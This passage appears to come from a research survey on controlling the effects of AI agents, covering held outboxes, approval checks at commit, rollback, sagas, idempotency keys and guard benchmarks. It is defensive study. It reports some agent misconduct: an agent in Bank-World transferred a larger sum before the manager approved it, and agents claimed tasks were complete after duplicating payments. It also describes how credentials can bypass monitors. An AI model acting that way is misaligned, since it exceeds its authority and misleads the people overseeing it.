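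### Cordon's speed and rollback

Chen and colleagues timed Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risky effect. Cordon caught all of these effects before commit. The times include waiting for approvals.

| Mode | Mean task time | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.55 s | 162 | 1.89 million |
| Cordon, everything approved | 31.35 s | 119 | 1.36 million |
| Cordon, risks rejected | 23.64 s | 125 | 1.42 million |

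Rejecting risks was faster than running without Cordon because it ended risky tasks early, so part of the time saved came from leaving work unfinished. Approving everything added 5.8 seconds, or 23%. Since every workflow was risky, these times don't measure how much Cordon would slow down mostly harmless work. Copying the working folder for each command also takes longer as the folder grows.

In a separate test, the researchers scripted five ways for an agent to damage a project, ran each three times, undid the damage and checked whether work could resume. They compared Cordon with Git, a widely used version-control system.

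| Method | Median rollback time | Runs that could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 12 of 15 |

The last column shows the important difference, since a few milliseconds would go unnoticed. Git's restore and reset commands left behind new files that Git had never tracked. Adding its clean command removed those files, and the remaining failures occurred when the agent had changed file permissions. The comparison with plain restore therefore overstates Cordon's advantage. Compared with a developer who knows to run both commands, Cordon did better on only one of the five kinds of damage. The full path, including the failed step and the check that work could resume, took longer with Cordon (179 ms) than with any of the Git methods (100 to 111 ms).

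Cordon did not noticeably harm ordinary work, but the evidence for this is thin. On a subset of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the agent succeeded 87.5% of the time without Cordon and 90.0% with it, a difference of one task if the subset had 40. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the agent solved every task with and without Cordon, so those tasks were easy for it.

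### What a monitor can enforce by holding

Computer-security theory helps explain why holding is stronger than blocking. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation is final. Write $\tau$ for the steps so far, $\sigma$ for any steps that might follow, and $P$ for the policy. The requirement is

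$$\neg P(\tau) \Rightarrow \neg P(\tau\sigma) \quad \text{for every } \sigma.$$

"Never delete the backup" meets this requirement because nothing the program does later can make the deletion acceptable. One of Schneider's examples, "send nothing after reading a file", also meets it.

The policy "no charge without a receipt" does not meet this condition. A run that charges a customer and then ends breaks the policy, but a run that charges the customer and then sends a receipt satisfies it. A monitor that can only stop the program has to either allow the charge or stop the run when the agent requests it. If the monitor allows the charge and the agent then crashes, the customer has paid without getting a receipt. If it stops the program, it may block a run that would have sent one. Schneider shows that a monitor that must guarantee the policy has to stop the program, because the run might end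 at any point.

Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, gave monitors two further powers. They can suppress an action without ending the program, and they can insert actions of their own. A monitor with both powers can handle the charge as follows:

1. The agent requests the charge. The monitor suppresses it and keeps a record of it.
2. The agent requests the receipt. The monitor inserts the charge and then lets the receipt through.
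3. If the run ends before the agent requests a receipt, the customer has paid nothing.

An outbox works this way. Using insertion alone, the monitor can instead let the charge through and send the receipt itself if the agent finishes without sending it. Bauer and colleagues show that this requires a reliable signal that the program is about to end. A harness normally has this signal because it can detect the end of the agent loop, but a crash gives no warning.

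The extra power depends on delay being harmless. Under Bauer and colleagues' strict definition of enforcement, a monitor must let each action of a permitted run through immediately, so holding the charge for even a second counts as interference. A customer who ends up with the same charge and receipt would probably not mind the delay. Delay matters more in the Slack example, because the on-call team needs the notification while the service is down. If the agent investigates for an hour, a message held until the end arrives an hour late. Urgent messages therefore need to be checked separately and released before the task ends.

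Holding effects also doesn't make every policy enforceable. Whether a message reveals a key depends partly on what the message would have contained if the key had been different, which a record of a single run doesn't show. Schneider concludes that monitors can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule, which may also forbid harmless runs. Cordon enforces such a rule by banning paths from secrets to unauthorised destinations. This ban is much less strict than "send nothing after reading a file", but it can still raise false alarms.

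### Filtering only what the agent says

A filter on outgoing text also acts just before release and is much easier to build than a system like Cordon, but it can miss a secret that has been reworded.

The guard model in *AgentDoG 1.5* receives the whole run but can hold back only the agent's final reply. The paper therefore tests it on cases in which blocking the reply could still prevent the harm. It uses only 35 cases from CIK-Bench, a set of attacks on personal agents, because many of the original attacks did their damage through earlier actions. The larger of the two guard models tested cut the share of unsafe replies delivered from 94% to 43% in those cases, and from 42% to 27% in 260 attempts to extract hidden prompts and similar information.

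A third test had 16 cases and counted a run as unsafe if the final reply reported that the agent had completed a harmful financial action. The guard reduced the number of unsafe runs from nine to three. But if an agent has actually moved the money, blocking the reply doesn't reverse the transfer and only hides it from the user.

### When the agent needs a real reply

The solution to the receipt problem works only if the agent can write the receipt before the charge goes through. If the receipt has to include the bank's transaction number, the agent must wait for the bank, while the monitor waits for the receipt before it contacts the bank.

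*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this deadlock by holding only some effects. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee. The agent therefore gets the providers' real confirmations. Atomix holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

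In tests with a real mail and web-message receiver, Atomix released none of the 500 messages that should not have gone out and all 500 that should have. Two other designs that held the messages did equally well, so the result supports holding in general rather than Atomix in particular. The result also depends on correct labels. When the researchers mislabeled the messaging tool so that Atomix did not hold its messages, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages got out.

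A placeholder reply is enough for a confirmation email because the rest of the task doesn't depend on an answer. But the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" had to ask a colleague where to find some code, and a reply saying its question was queued would not have helped. The harness has to release such a question before the agent can continue, so the checker must judge it without knowing what the agent will do with the answer. If a task needs ten answers from outside, the harness has to release effects at least ten times, and holding starts to resemble a tool-call gate with a better record of earlier steps.

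Effects are also easier to hold back in some services than in others. miclchen notes in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* that Gmail has drafts, Slack has scheduled messages and Google Calendar has tentative events. A customer database may have no equivalent, so a developer would have to store the proposed changes elsewhere and apply them after approval.

Holding an action can also cause mistakes in the agent's later actions. For example, the agent may treat a held email as sent and write a follow-up that refers to it. If a reviewer rejects the first email and approves the second, the recipient gets a follow-up to an email they never received. Telling the agent that the first email is still awaiting review makes this less likely, but the agent then has to plan for both approval and rejection.

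If people do the checking, holding effects back replaces many interruptions with one review. miclchen describes a recruiting agent that leaves 17 actions for review after an hour's work, and guesses that a person could skim them in three to five minutes. Nobody measured this, and miclchen also warns that a reviewer might approve a large batch without noticing one harmful action in it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown one at a time, so there is little reason to expect people who skim a list to do better.

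### Releasing an effect exactly once

The harness may crash while releasing the effects after a check succeeds. This is a long-standing problem in fault-tolerant computing, known as the output-commit problem. The standard precaution is to make the state that produced an output recoverable before sending the output.

As a similar precaution, Cordon writes a manifest before it commits anything, listing the file changes and messages it is about to release. How it recovers from a crash depends on how far the task had got.

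| Moment of the crash | Cordon's response |
|---|---|
| Before any command has run | Aborts the task |
| While commands are running | Asks a person to review the task |
| During validation | Validates again |
| After validation, while moving files into place | Finishes if the files still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |
| After a message may have gone out | Does not resend without evidence that the first attempt failed |

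The last row is the difficult one because a harness that crashes just after sending a payment request may have no record of whether the payment went through. Sending the request again could pay the supplier twice, and not sending it could leave the supplier unpaid. An idempotency key solves this if the bank recognises the key and ignores the repeat. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) tested a lost reply of this kind, and the retry caused no duplicate. It also notes that an outside service may not recognise repeats by itself, in which case the connecting software has to handle them.

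When a task has two irreversible effects, one can also succeed while the other fails. For example, the harness might pay a supplier and then fail to send the message that the contract requires. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no harness can guarantee that either both happen or neither does, because that would take cooperation from the bank and the mail service. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and reports which effects went out.

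### Permission that lapses while the work waits

The longer work is held, the more time the facts and permissions it depends on have to change. A harness can compare a file's version or fingerprint just before it acts, as described earlier for approvals at the tool call. But this comparison won't detect the loss of permission to publish the file if the file itself hasn't changed.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with Atomix. With checks only on the item being published, all ten test publications went ahead, although the approval behind six of them had expired or been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro then had the system check the approval in the same indivisible step as the publication. The four authorised publications still went ahead, and the system refused the other six. In two of those six, the owner had withdrawn approval after an earlier check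 passed, so only a check at commit could have caught them.

Agents do not reliably notice such changes themselves. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the system prompt told models to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. In 36 runs per model, the approval or a condition changed partway through the task.

| Unauthorised completions, out of 36 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
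|---|---|---|
| No signal of the change | 25 | 30 |
| A tool to look up the current status | 2 | 22 |
| A notice of the change | 1 | 0 |

A notice worked very well for these two models, though less well for two smaller ones. But an owner can withdraw approval after the agent's last chance to read a notice, so the service that carries out the action still has to check that the approval stands.

That check must cover the exact action. In one run of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated bank, a manager had approved a transfer of $43,650. The agent found evidence for a larger amount, requested approval for $51,800 and read that the request was still pending. It transferred the $51,800 anyway, about three minutes before the manager approved that amount.

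Checking each condition separately can also go wrong. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. Somebody updates the ticket to version 8, and its owner issues approval 4 for the new version and then withdraws it. A check that asks "is any approval still valid?" finds approval 3. A check that asks "does any approval cover version 8?" finds approval 4. Both answers are yes, but no valid approval covers the current ticket. Santos-Grueiro's rule requires one justification $J$ that meets every condition $s$:

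$$\exists J\ \forall s:\ \mathrm{Meets}(J,s), \quad \text{which is stronger than} \quad \forall s\ \exists J:\ \mathrm{Meets}(J,s).$$

Often one service holds the approvals and another holds the data, so neither can check both in a single step. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a single-use reservation that covers one exact action and soon expires. The data service uses up the reservation in the same step as it makes the change. If the owner withdraws approval in the meantime, the reservation still works until it expires, so a change can go through without current approval, but only for a short time. The operator has even less control after a request leaves for an outside service. *Matoi* (2026) notes that withdrawing permission locally can't recall a request already sent to the code-hosting site GitHub.

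When the check fails, the harness can discard the affected parts of the finished work and have the agent redo them, as Salas proposes. The agent's output counts only as a proposal, which lists the policies and facts it relied on and the model that produced it. If any of these has changed by the time of release, the agent reruns the work that depended on it. In a small test with three runs, a tax rule changed after an agent had finished the checks on a new supplier. The system repeated the tax check and kept the legal one.

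Rerunning is safe but can waste a lot of work when several agents try to change the same thing. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, 16 workers at a time prepared changes to one shared record. The first change created a new version, and the other 15 failed because they were based on the old one.

A check at commit can catch only violations of the conditions it covers. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a check that allowed all 700 harmless cases but also allowed invalid effects in 25% of a full set of attacks, which exploited conditions it did not cover. Comparing the actual changes with the approval can catch some mistakes that a check of the request would miss. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a method that makes this comparison before commit and rejected the mismatched changes in all 39 combinations of task and fault tested.

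### Effects that never reach the outbox

Holding works only on actions that pass through the harness. Salas ran a test in which 18 effects went through the official route and eight more used a credential that bypassed it. The official record was consistent and complete by its own rules, but it contained none of the eight. Comparing it with the receiving service's log revealed all eight within about an eighth of a second, but only after they had happened. The test assumed that the service logged everything.

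An operator who relies on an outbox must therefore keep the credentials for sending and paying away from the agent, so that only the outbox can use them. A sandbox can do this and can also block network connections that would bypass the outbox. Cordon either rejects tools that cannot describe their effects or records them as violations. Recording a violation helps with later repair but does not hold the effect back.

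Reading can also have irreversible effects. Salas notes that a search request or a call to an outside model sends out data that nobody can take back. If an agent preparing a confidential merger searches the web for both companies' names, the search reveals the connection to the search provider before anything reaches the outbox. Holding the search would protect the secret, but the agent would have to continue without the results.

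## The case for letting the agent act and repairing afterwards

An agent that acts immediately works with real replies, and its reviewer can judge real consequences. Suppose the agent that tidies a website wants to delete an old image. A tool-call gate has to predict whether any page still uses it. If the agent deletes the image first, a program that looks for missing files can check this in seconds, and the developer can restore the image from the project's history, which is less disruptive than interrupting the agent to prevent the mistake.

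*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of this position. It proposes "post-facto" validation, in which a user checks what a model's action did rather than approving the action beforehand. The approach needs both a way to undo actions and limits on the damage they can do.

Prevention also interferes with useful work. Tight sandbox limits lowered the success rate of every agent that Davidovich and colleagues tested, and several guard models refused a third or more of harmless requests. Many people already choose to supervise agents more loosely. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes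 that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. However, these figures don't measure whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from the traffic of customers who build their own agents. Claude judged each call from its context, including the instructions and the conversation. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. A gate on every call would therefore examine about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one.

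The share of tasks that include an irreversible action is probably much higher than the share of calls, because a task can involve hundreds of calls. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain jobs, though. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, and sampling by call gives extra weight to agents that make many small edits. An agent that answers customers' emails would have a very different share of irreversible actions.

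The classification is also uncertain because Claude could not always tell real actions from tests, and a conversation may not show whether a deleted file has a copy elsewhere.

### Going back to a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved state that a system can return to. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, explain why saving the agent's files is not enough. If an agent cleans up a database and writes a report on its changes, restoring only the files removes the report but leaves the changes. Their system, Planarian, saves both sides together:

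1. It waits for running tool calls to finish, blocks new ones and freezes the sandbox.
2. It saves the sandbox's files and the memory of its running programs, storing only what has changed since the last snapshot where it can.
3. It notes how far the agent has got in its sequence of calls to the database.

To return to a snapshot, Planarian reverses the database changes made since, starting with the most recent, and then restores the files and programs. It can reverse each change because it saves the old rows beforehand and records which rows the change added.

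Snapshots added about 1% to the time for nine system-administration tasks and 3% for 50 database tasks. The added time is small partly because Planarian can take snapshots while the model generates its next response. Being able to go back can also improve an agent's work. In the game Mario, an agent that could return to an earlier state and try something else scored 15 times as much as one that could not, and in two other games it scored 1.4 times as much.

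Planarian assumes that nobody else is changing the data the agent uses. In a shared database, restoring old rows could erase a colleague's work, as restoring old files did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. The prototype can reverse changes only in SQL databases, and it rejects any call that it cannot make reversible, so its repairs depend on a check before the call runs. A snapshot helps only if the agent cannot delete it along with the original.

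Even a perfect restoration may leave the cause of the error in place. Wang and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### Cancelling a trip in reverse

An agent's operator can't take a snapshot of an airline's booking system, so undoing a booking requires a compensating action. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem described a way to organise such actions, which they called a saga. Each step $T_i$ has a compensating action $C_i$. If the first $j$ steps succeed and the next one fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

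$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_2, C_1.$$

Suppose an agent is arranging a trip that needs a flight, a hotel and a car:

1. It books a flight for €300 and saves the booking number and cancellation terms.
2. It books a hotel for €400.
3. It tries to rent a car, but the company has none left.
4. It cancels the hotel, which is free.
5. It cancels the flight, and the airline keeps €60.

The reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one, such as when the hotel gave a discount to the airline's passengers. Unlike restoring a snapshot, running the saga does not recreate the original situation. The traveller is €60 poorer, and another guest may have gone elsewhere while the agent held the last room.

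The agent could have reduced the cost by booking the car first, since that step was the most likely to fail, and leaving the expensive cancellation until last. It could also have tried another rental company before cancelling anything.

Compensating actions can fail too. If the hotel's website is down, the harness has to record the outstanding cancellation and retry it later. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for recovery from faults, lists failure during compensation as a separate category but does not test it.

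The saga also depends on the agent knowing which steps succeeded. If the rental company's reply never arrives, the agent may not know whether it has a car to cancel.

### When a reply goes missing

In a lost acknowledgment, the service makes the requested change, but its confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent then can't tell whether to repeat the request. The same problem arises when a harness crashes just after sending a payment.

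Sah and colleagues tested this fault on 12 workflows, including subscription renewals, bank transfers and database changes. They ran each workflow in pairs, once normally and once with a lost acknowledgment, to separate an agent's ability to do the task from its ability to recover. The main study used 2,880 pairs of runs and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The agents succeeded in 83.54% of the normal runs. In the pairs where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the fault, finishing the task without duplicating any effect, only 46.72% of the time.

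The study compared three ways of handling the fault. The first repeated the request up to three times. The second attached an idempotency key so that the service could recognise a repeat. The third kept a local journal of changes but could not check what the service had done.

| Method | Recovered, where the normal run succeeded | Trials with duplicate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 42.77% | 53.33% |
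| Idempotency keys | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Local journal | 43.89% | 51.67% |

Attaching a key to a request prevents duplicates only if the service stores the key and ignores repeats. Only three of the 12 workflows used a service that did this, and none of those three produced duplicates when the requests carried keys. Three others were safe for different reasons; one database, for example, refused to make the same structural change twice. The other six had no protection and produced all the remaining duplicates, which occurred in 436 of their 480 trials. This mix of services explains why keys helped so little on average. With only 12 workflows, the overall gain in recovery could also be due to chance.

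Larger models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 together succeeded in 79% of normal runs, but they recovered in 21% of cases when the system simply repeated requests and in 33% when it used keys. Sah and colleagues then changed all 12 workflows so that the services honoured keys. Recovery rose to 97.24%, with no duplicates in 960 trials. Invalid output from the models caused the few remaining failures.

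In four workflows where the researchers could test faults that interrupted a change halfway, repeating the request never led to recovery, with or without keys. Checking the service's state before retrying worked in 26% of cases. In one of the failures, an interrupted Git operation left behind a lock file that blocked the next attempt, and the agent had no suitable repair for it.

UndoBench mostly measures whether an agent can finish a task without creating a second effect that would need undoing. Despite its name, it provides little evidence about undoing effects. Sah and colleagues left snapshots and sagas out of the main comparison because the agents couldn't snapshot remote services and had no compensating actions to use.

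### What frontier models do

UndoBench's simplest method retries after any error, so its results may reflect automatic retries more than a model's judgment. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, let the models decide what to do. The study's benchmark, LIMBO, has six simulated services and 12 kinds of fault. Li tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 runs across all experiments.

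The six frontier models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs where an acknowledgment was lost, because they usually checked whether the first request had worked before sending another. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced duplicates in about 14% of runs with faults that a check could resolve, compared with 66% of its UndoBench trials with automatic retries. The tasks differed, but another of Li's experiments supports the idea that checking first prevents duplicates. When software retried failed requests without telling the model, the share of runs that finished the task without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%.

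Checking fails when the original request is late rather than lost. Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay a supplier:

1. The request gets stuck in a queue, and the agent receives a timeout error.
2. The agent checks the list of payments and finds nothing.
3. It sends the request again, and the bank pays the supplier.
4. The bank reaches the original request and pays the supplier a second time.

The frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of runs with this fault and in 74% of runs where the network delivered one request twice. The second fault produces no error for the agent to notice.

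Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the late-request problem without a limit on how late a request can be. Compare a run in which the request is lost with one in which it arrives after a delay of $\delta$. Let $\lambda$ be the time before a completed payment appears in the list. Until the late payment appears, the agent receives the same information in both runs. Suppose its strategy always completes the payment within time $T$ when the original request is lost. The strategy must then send a second request within that time, so it will pay twice in the other run whenever

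$$\delta > T + \lambda.$$

This is another case of the earlier argument about missing evidence.

Waiting works if the service guarantees a short maximum delay. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, software that assumed a two-minute maximum and waited that long before checking achieved 99% success without duplicates. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that assumed a one-hour maximum achieved only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every service supported idempotency keys and the software attached them, success was 94% and runs averaged 1.5 minutes.

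Across all the faults tested, offering keys everywhere cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. When agents retried after a late request and reused the original key, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates in those tests came from agents that sent their first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. The harness can prevent both errors by creating one key for each intended action and attaching it to every attempt.

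Being able to check an action's result can make agents less careful. Frontier models duplicated about 28% of actions on services with up-to-date records, but only 13% on services where they couldn't look up the result. Without a lookup, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases. An operator who can inspect the service directly may therefore prevent duplicates that an agent would make if it relied on its own check.

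### Why restoring an agent can repeat a payment

Rolling an agent back creates a similar problem, because the agent loses its memory of an action that the outside world has already recorded. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pays Bob $500 and crashes during a later step. The software restores the agent to a point before the payment, so the agent pays Bob again, giving him $1,000 in total.

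An ordinary program would usually repeat the same request with the same reference number, so the bank could recognise the repeat. A language model writes the request again and may generate a different number, which makes the payment look new. In a simulated bank, all ten trials with a restoration produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without one did. Zheng and colleagues also reviewed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guaranteed that a tool's action would happen only once.

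Calculating the key from the request's contents, as UndoBench does, solves only part of the problem. If the restored agent changes a word in the payment description, the key changes too. And if the user wants to send Bob $500 twice, both requests have the same key, so the bank ignores the second. The harness needs to keep its own record of each intended action somewhere the restoration does not erase.

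ACRFence is a proposed design that keeps such a record for irreversible actions. After a restoration, a language model compares each new request with the record. If a payment request matches the recorded amount and recipient, the agent receives the saved reply and the payment does not run again. If the recipient differs, ACRFence blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built ACRFence, and the model that compares requests could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* describes an existing system, Crab, that likewise gives a restored agent saved responses so that it does not repeat completed actions.

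Planarian handles the same problem by reversing the recorded database changes before it restores the agent's files. It keeps the agent's conversation and adds a notice about the rollback, so the agent can still see what it tried. Planarian would refuse payments and other actions that it can't reverse, so a record like ACRFence's is more useful for those.

An agent restored to its state just after a manager approved an action may try to use that approval again. The service has to record which approvals it has already accepted, because the agent's restored state doesn't show whether an approval has been used.

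Restoration can also go wrong. *SecondChance* (2026) is a benchmark that restarts agents just after an error to test whether they can correct it. Before each agent continues, the software compares the restored environment with recorded tool outputs, database values or file fingerprints. An operator could make the same comparison before letting an agent resume real work.

### Detecting and repairing an incident

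Repair can't begin until someone notices the damage. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action, so a person who read only the final message would have had no reason to investigate. In the failures that Wang and colleagues analysed, an agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but none of the responses removed the bad state.

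Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, adapt the incident-response procedures of computer-security teams to agents. In AIR, an operator writes rules in ordinary language that describe what to check after a tool call and how to respond. One example deals with an agent that copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder:

1. *Detect.* After the agent runs Python code, it checks the folders and its recent actions for an exposed copy.
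2. *Contain.* It deletes the copy.
3. *Recover.* It confirms that no other sensitive files remain exposed, and AIR stops the original task.
4. *Prevent a repeat.* The agent writes a new rule based on the incident. In the example, the rule blocks future plans to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

The last step turns a repair into an early control, but the new rule can be too broad. This rule would also block someone with a good reason to copy a harmless settings file, so a person should review new rules before they become permanent.

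AIR handled most incidents in its tests, but it relies on the agent that made the mistake to recognise and repair it. For coding agents, the check took about 7 seconds on average and the response another 11. A copied file could therefore stay exposed for about 18 seconds, long enough for another program to read it. For the two other kinds of agent tested, the checks made harmless tasks take about 40% longer. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, some of its remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file the agent could not recover.

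### What repair can't reach

Xiao and colleagues marked remediation as inapplicable for 18 of the 25 kinds of risky coding task they tested, because they judged the harm irreversible. That is probably too many, since several involve buggy code that a developer could still fix. But others involve reading sensitive files, deleting them or posting them online.

Disclosures show the limits of repair most clearly. After the Slack leak, the company could at least cancel the API key, but no similar fix exists when an agent emails a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person.

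Payments can cause further losses that the operator doesn't know about. Li counts a double charge as a failure even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer still paid twice. Suppose the second charge empties the customer's account and their rent payment fails. A refund returns the money but doesn't cover the landlord's late fee. To compensate the customer fully, the operator would have to find out about the fee and agree to pay it.

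Repair can also depend on someone outside the operator's control. Bob has to return the extra $500, and the airline has to accept the cancellation. An operator who lets an agent edit company files mostly risks the company's own work, but with payments and private messages, much of the risk falls on customers and others who never agreed to let the agent act first.

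## How much can be seen before an action takes effect

An operator who can't count on repairing harm needs a check that detects it before it happens. Advocates of different control placements disagree about how often that is possible. Reviewing a plan or tool call is enough if the danger is visible in the plan or call. Holding effects back is worth the delay only if important evidence often appears later, while the agent is working. Three studies from 2026 give the most direct evidence, but none settles the question for irreversible effects.

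### Cordon against stand-ins for other defences

Chen and colleagues compared Cordon, their system for holding back a whole task's effects, with existing kinds of defence. They used the 45 risky workflows from their speed test, which they had built by combining nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk:

- writing directly to a sensitive file
- writing to a sensitive file through a command
- sending out a secret that the agent had read earlier
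- using a command to send out something derived from a secret
- deleting a large number of files at once

Each of the 45 workflows tested one defence against one risk. The defences included prompt guards, checks on tool descriptions, sandbox rules, output filters and monitors that checked the record after a run. Without any defence, the harmful action took effect in all 45 workflows.

| Outcome | Existing kinds of defence | Cordon |
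|---|---|---|
| Stopped before commit | 14 | 45 |
| Noticed only after commit | 5 | 0 |
| Missed | 26 | 0 |

In one of the workflows, a routine-looking helper command makes the hidden write described earlier, changing the SSH settings. A gate that receives only the request can't detect this, because the request doesn't show which files the command will change. Cordon found the change by running the command on a private copy.

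In another workflow, an agent runs a clean-up command that deletes a large number of files. All of them are in a folder where the agent may delete things, so a sandbox allows the command. Cordon lists the files that the command would delete, finds more than its policy permits, and discards the deletions. The usefulness of this check depends on how well the limit was chosen. An agent asked to clear out thousands of old log files would exceed the same limit while doing its job.

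Cordon checked later than the other defences and also received more of the history. A gate that checked each message just before sending it, using Cordon's record of where the contents came from, would have the same evidence about a leaked secret, but the comparison included no such gate. The result shows that controls with narrow evidence miss a lot of harm, but it doesn't show that the tool call is too early for a check. The hidden write is a better argument for waiting, because Cordon got its evidence of that write by running the command.

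The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around risks that develop over several steps, which Cordon was designed to catch, and they used Cordon's own rules to define violations. They also tested stand-ins they had written to imitate each kind of defence, rather than the original products. Each stand-in was tested on only five workflows, too few to rank them. A defence that stops half of all such harms would stop one or none out of five about 19% of the time. Real operators also combine defences, but the test applied only one to each workflow.

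All 45 workflows were risky, so the comparison can't measure false alarms, and a control that blocked everything would also have scored 45. In the speed test, Cordon asked for approval 45 times when the simulated user approved everything, so it probably made at least some of its catches by asking a person. The person's answer then determines whether the harm happens, and people who review dangerous commands often approve them.

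### One control at each stage

*S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested controls one at a time on tasks in a simulated household. Its benchmark has 675 tasks, half of them harmless counterparts of the dangerous ones. The agent has tools such as "put", "pour" and "turn on". In the main tests, each task combined a harmless job with a dangerous one, such as moving a book to a table and then pouring water onto the television.

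The researchers introduced the danger at one of six points: the user's request, the agent's memory, its plan, its choice of tool, the action, or a tool's output. To make the action go wrong, they let the agent plan and request something harmless, then changed the simulated room as though something else had happened. For example, water meant for a plant might end up on an electrical appliance.

The table covers four of the six points. The first number in each cell is the percentage of hazards the agent carried out. The second is the percentage of tasks in which the agent finished the harmless job and the control prevented the hazard.

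| Control | Danger in the request | Danger in the choice of tool | Danger in the action itself | Danger in a tool's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 0 | 58 / 42 | 96 / 0 | 55 / 45 |
| Input filter | 39 / 61 | 64 / 33 | 96 / 0 | 56 / 44 |
| Planning rules (AgentSpec) | 9 / 66 | 51 / 49 | 91 / 0 | 25 / 75 |
| Tool-selection rules (AgentSpec) | 2 / 88 | 2 / 98 | 98 / 0 | 2 / 79 |
| Check after execution (AIR) | 2 / 69 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 100 | 2 / 75 |
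| Observation filter (ParseData) | 100 / 0 | 78 / 22 | 96 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| LlamaFirewall | 59 / 1 | 62 / 0 | 96 / 0 | 26 / 56 |
| SafeHarness | 7 / 31 | 2 / 11 | 91 / 0 | 4 / 75 |
| S³, blocking only | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 9 |
| S³, blocking and repair | 0 / 100 | 0 / 98 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

LlamaFirewall and SafeHarness each combine several controls, and S³ combines all six single-stage controls under one guard agent.

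Early controls did badly when the danger arose later. The planning rules stopped most hazards that came from the request, but they let about half through when the agent had a harmless plan and then made a dangerous tool call. When the action departed from a harmless plan, every single-stage control except AIR, the incident-response system, let more than 88% of hazards through. This is largely due to the test's design, since the researchers introduced the danger after most of those controls had finished checking. The result shows that such a danger would get past them, but not how often one occurs in real work.

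The same table contains good evidence for checking tool calls. The tool-selection rules kept hazards to about 2% or less at five of the six points, including when the danger came from the request or the agent's memory. This supports the earlier argument that a gate can stop a harmful call whatever led to it. But the researchers fitted the rules to this benchmark's hazards and warn that the rules may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

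### When a repaired hazard counts as prevented

AIR checks for trouble only after a tool call has run, so it could not have prevented hazards in which the action itself went wrong. The study still recorded 0% of these hazards as carried out, because it counted a hazard as prevented if the guard agent cleaned up afterwards. This follows from the results for the two versions of S³, which both detected every hazard of this kind. The share carried out was 100% for the version that could only block and 0% for the version that could also repair.

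Cleaning up the water on the appliance means turning the appliance off and removing the water. In a real kitchen, the appliance might already have short-circuited. The benchmark's hazards also include breaking a laptop and running a microwave with a credit card inside. If any of these were among the repaired cases, the simulation allowed a repair that would be impossible in a real home.

Where effects are irreversible, AIR's 0% counts as a failure to prevent the harm, as does the full S³ system's 0% when the action itself went wrong. AIR's low figures in the other columns may also come from repair. The study gives useful evidence about stopping harmful requests before they run, but it does not test irreversible harm wherever the result depended on cleaning up.

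### Stopping the hazard but losing the task

Preventing the hazard often kept the agent from finishing the harmless part of the task. With blocking alone, S³ stopped every hazard except those in the action itself, but it safely completed at most 15% of tasks at any of the six points. With repair, it safely completed at least 98%. Some repairs happen before any damage, such as removing a planted instruction from a tool's result or telling the agent to skip the dangerous job and continue with the other one, so they are just as useful when the harm would be irreversible.

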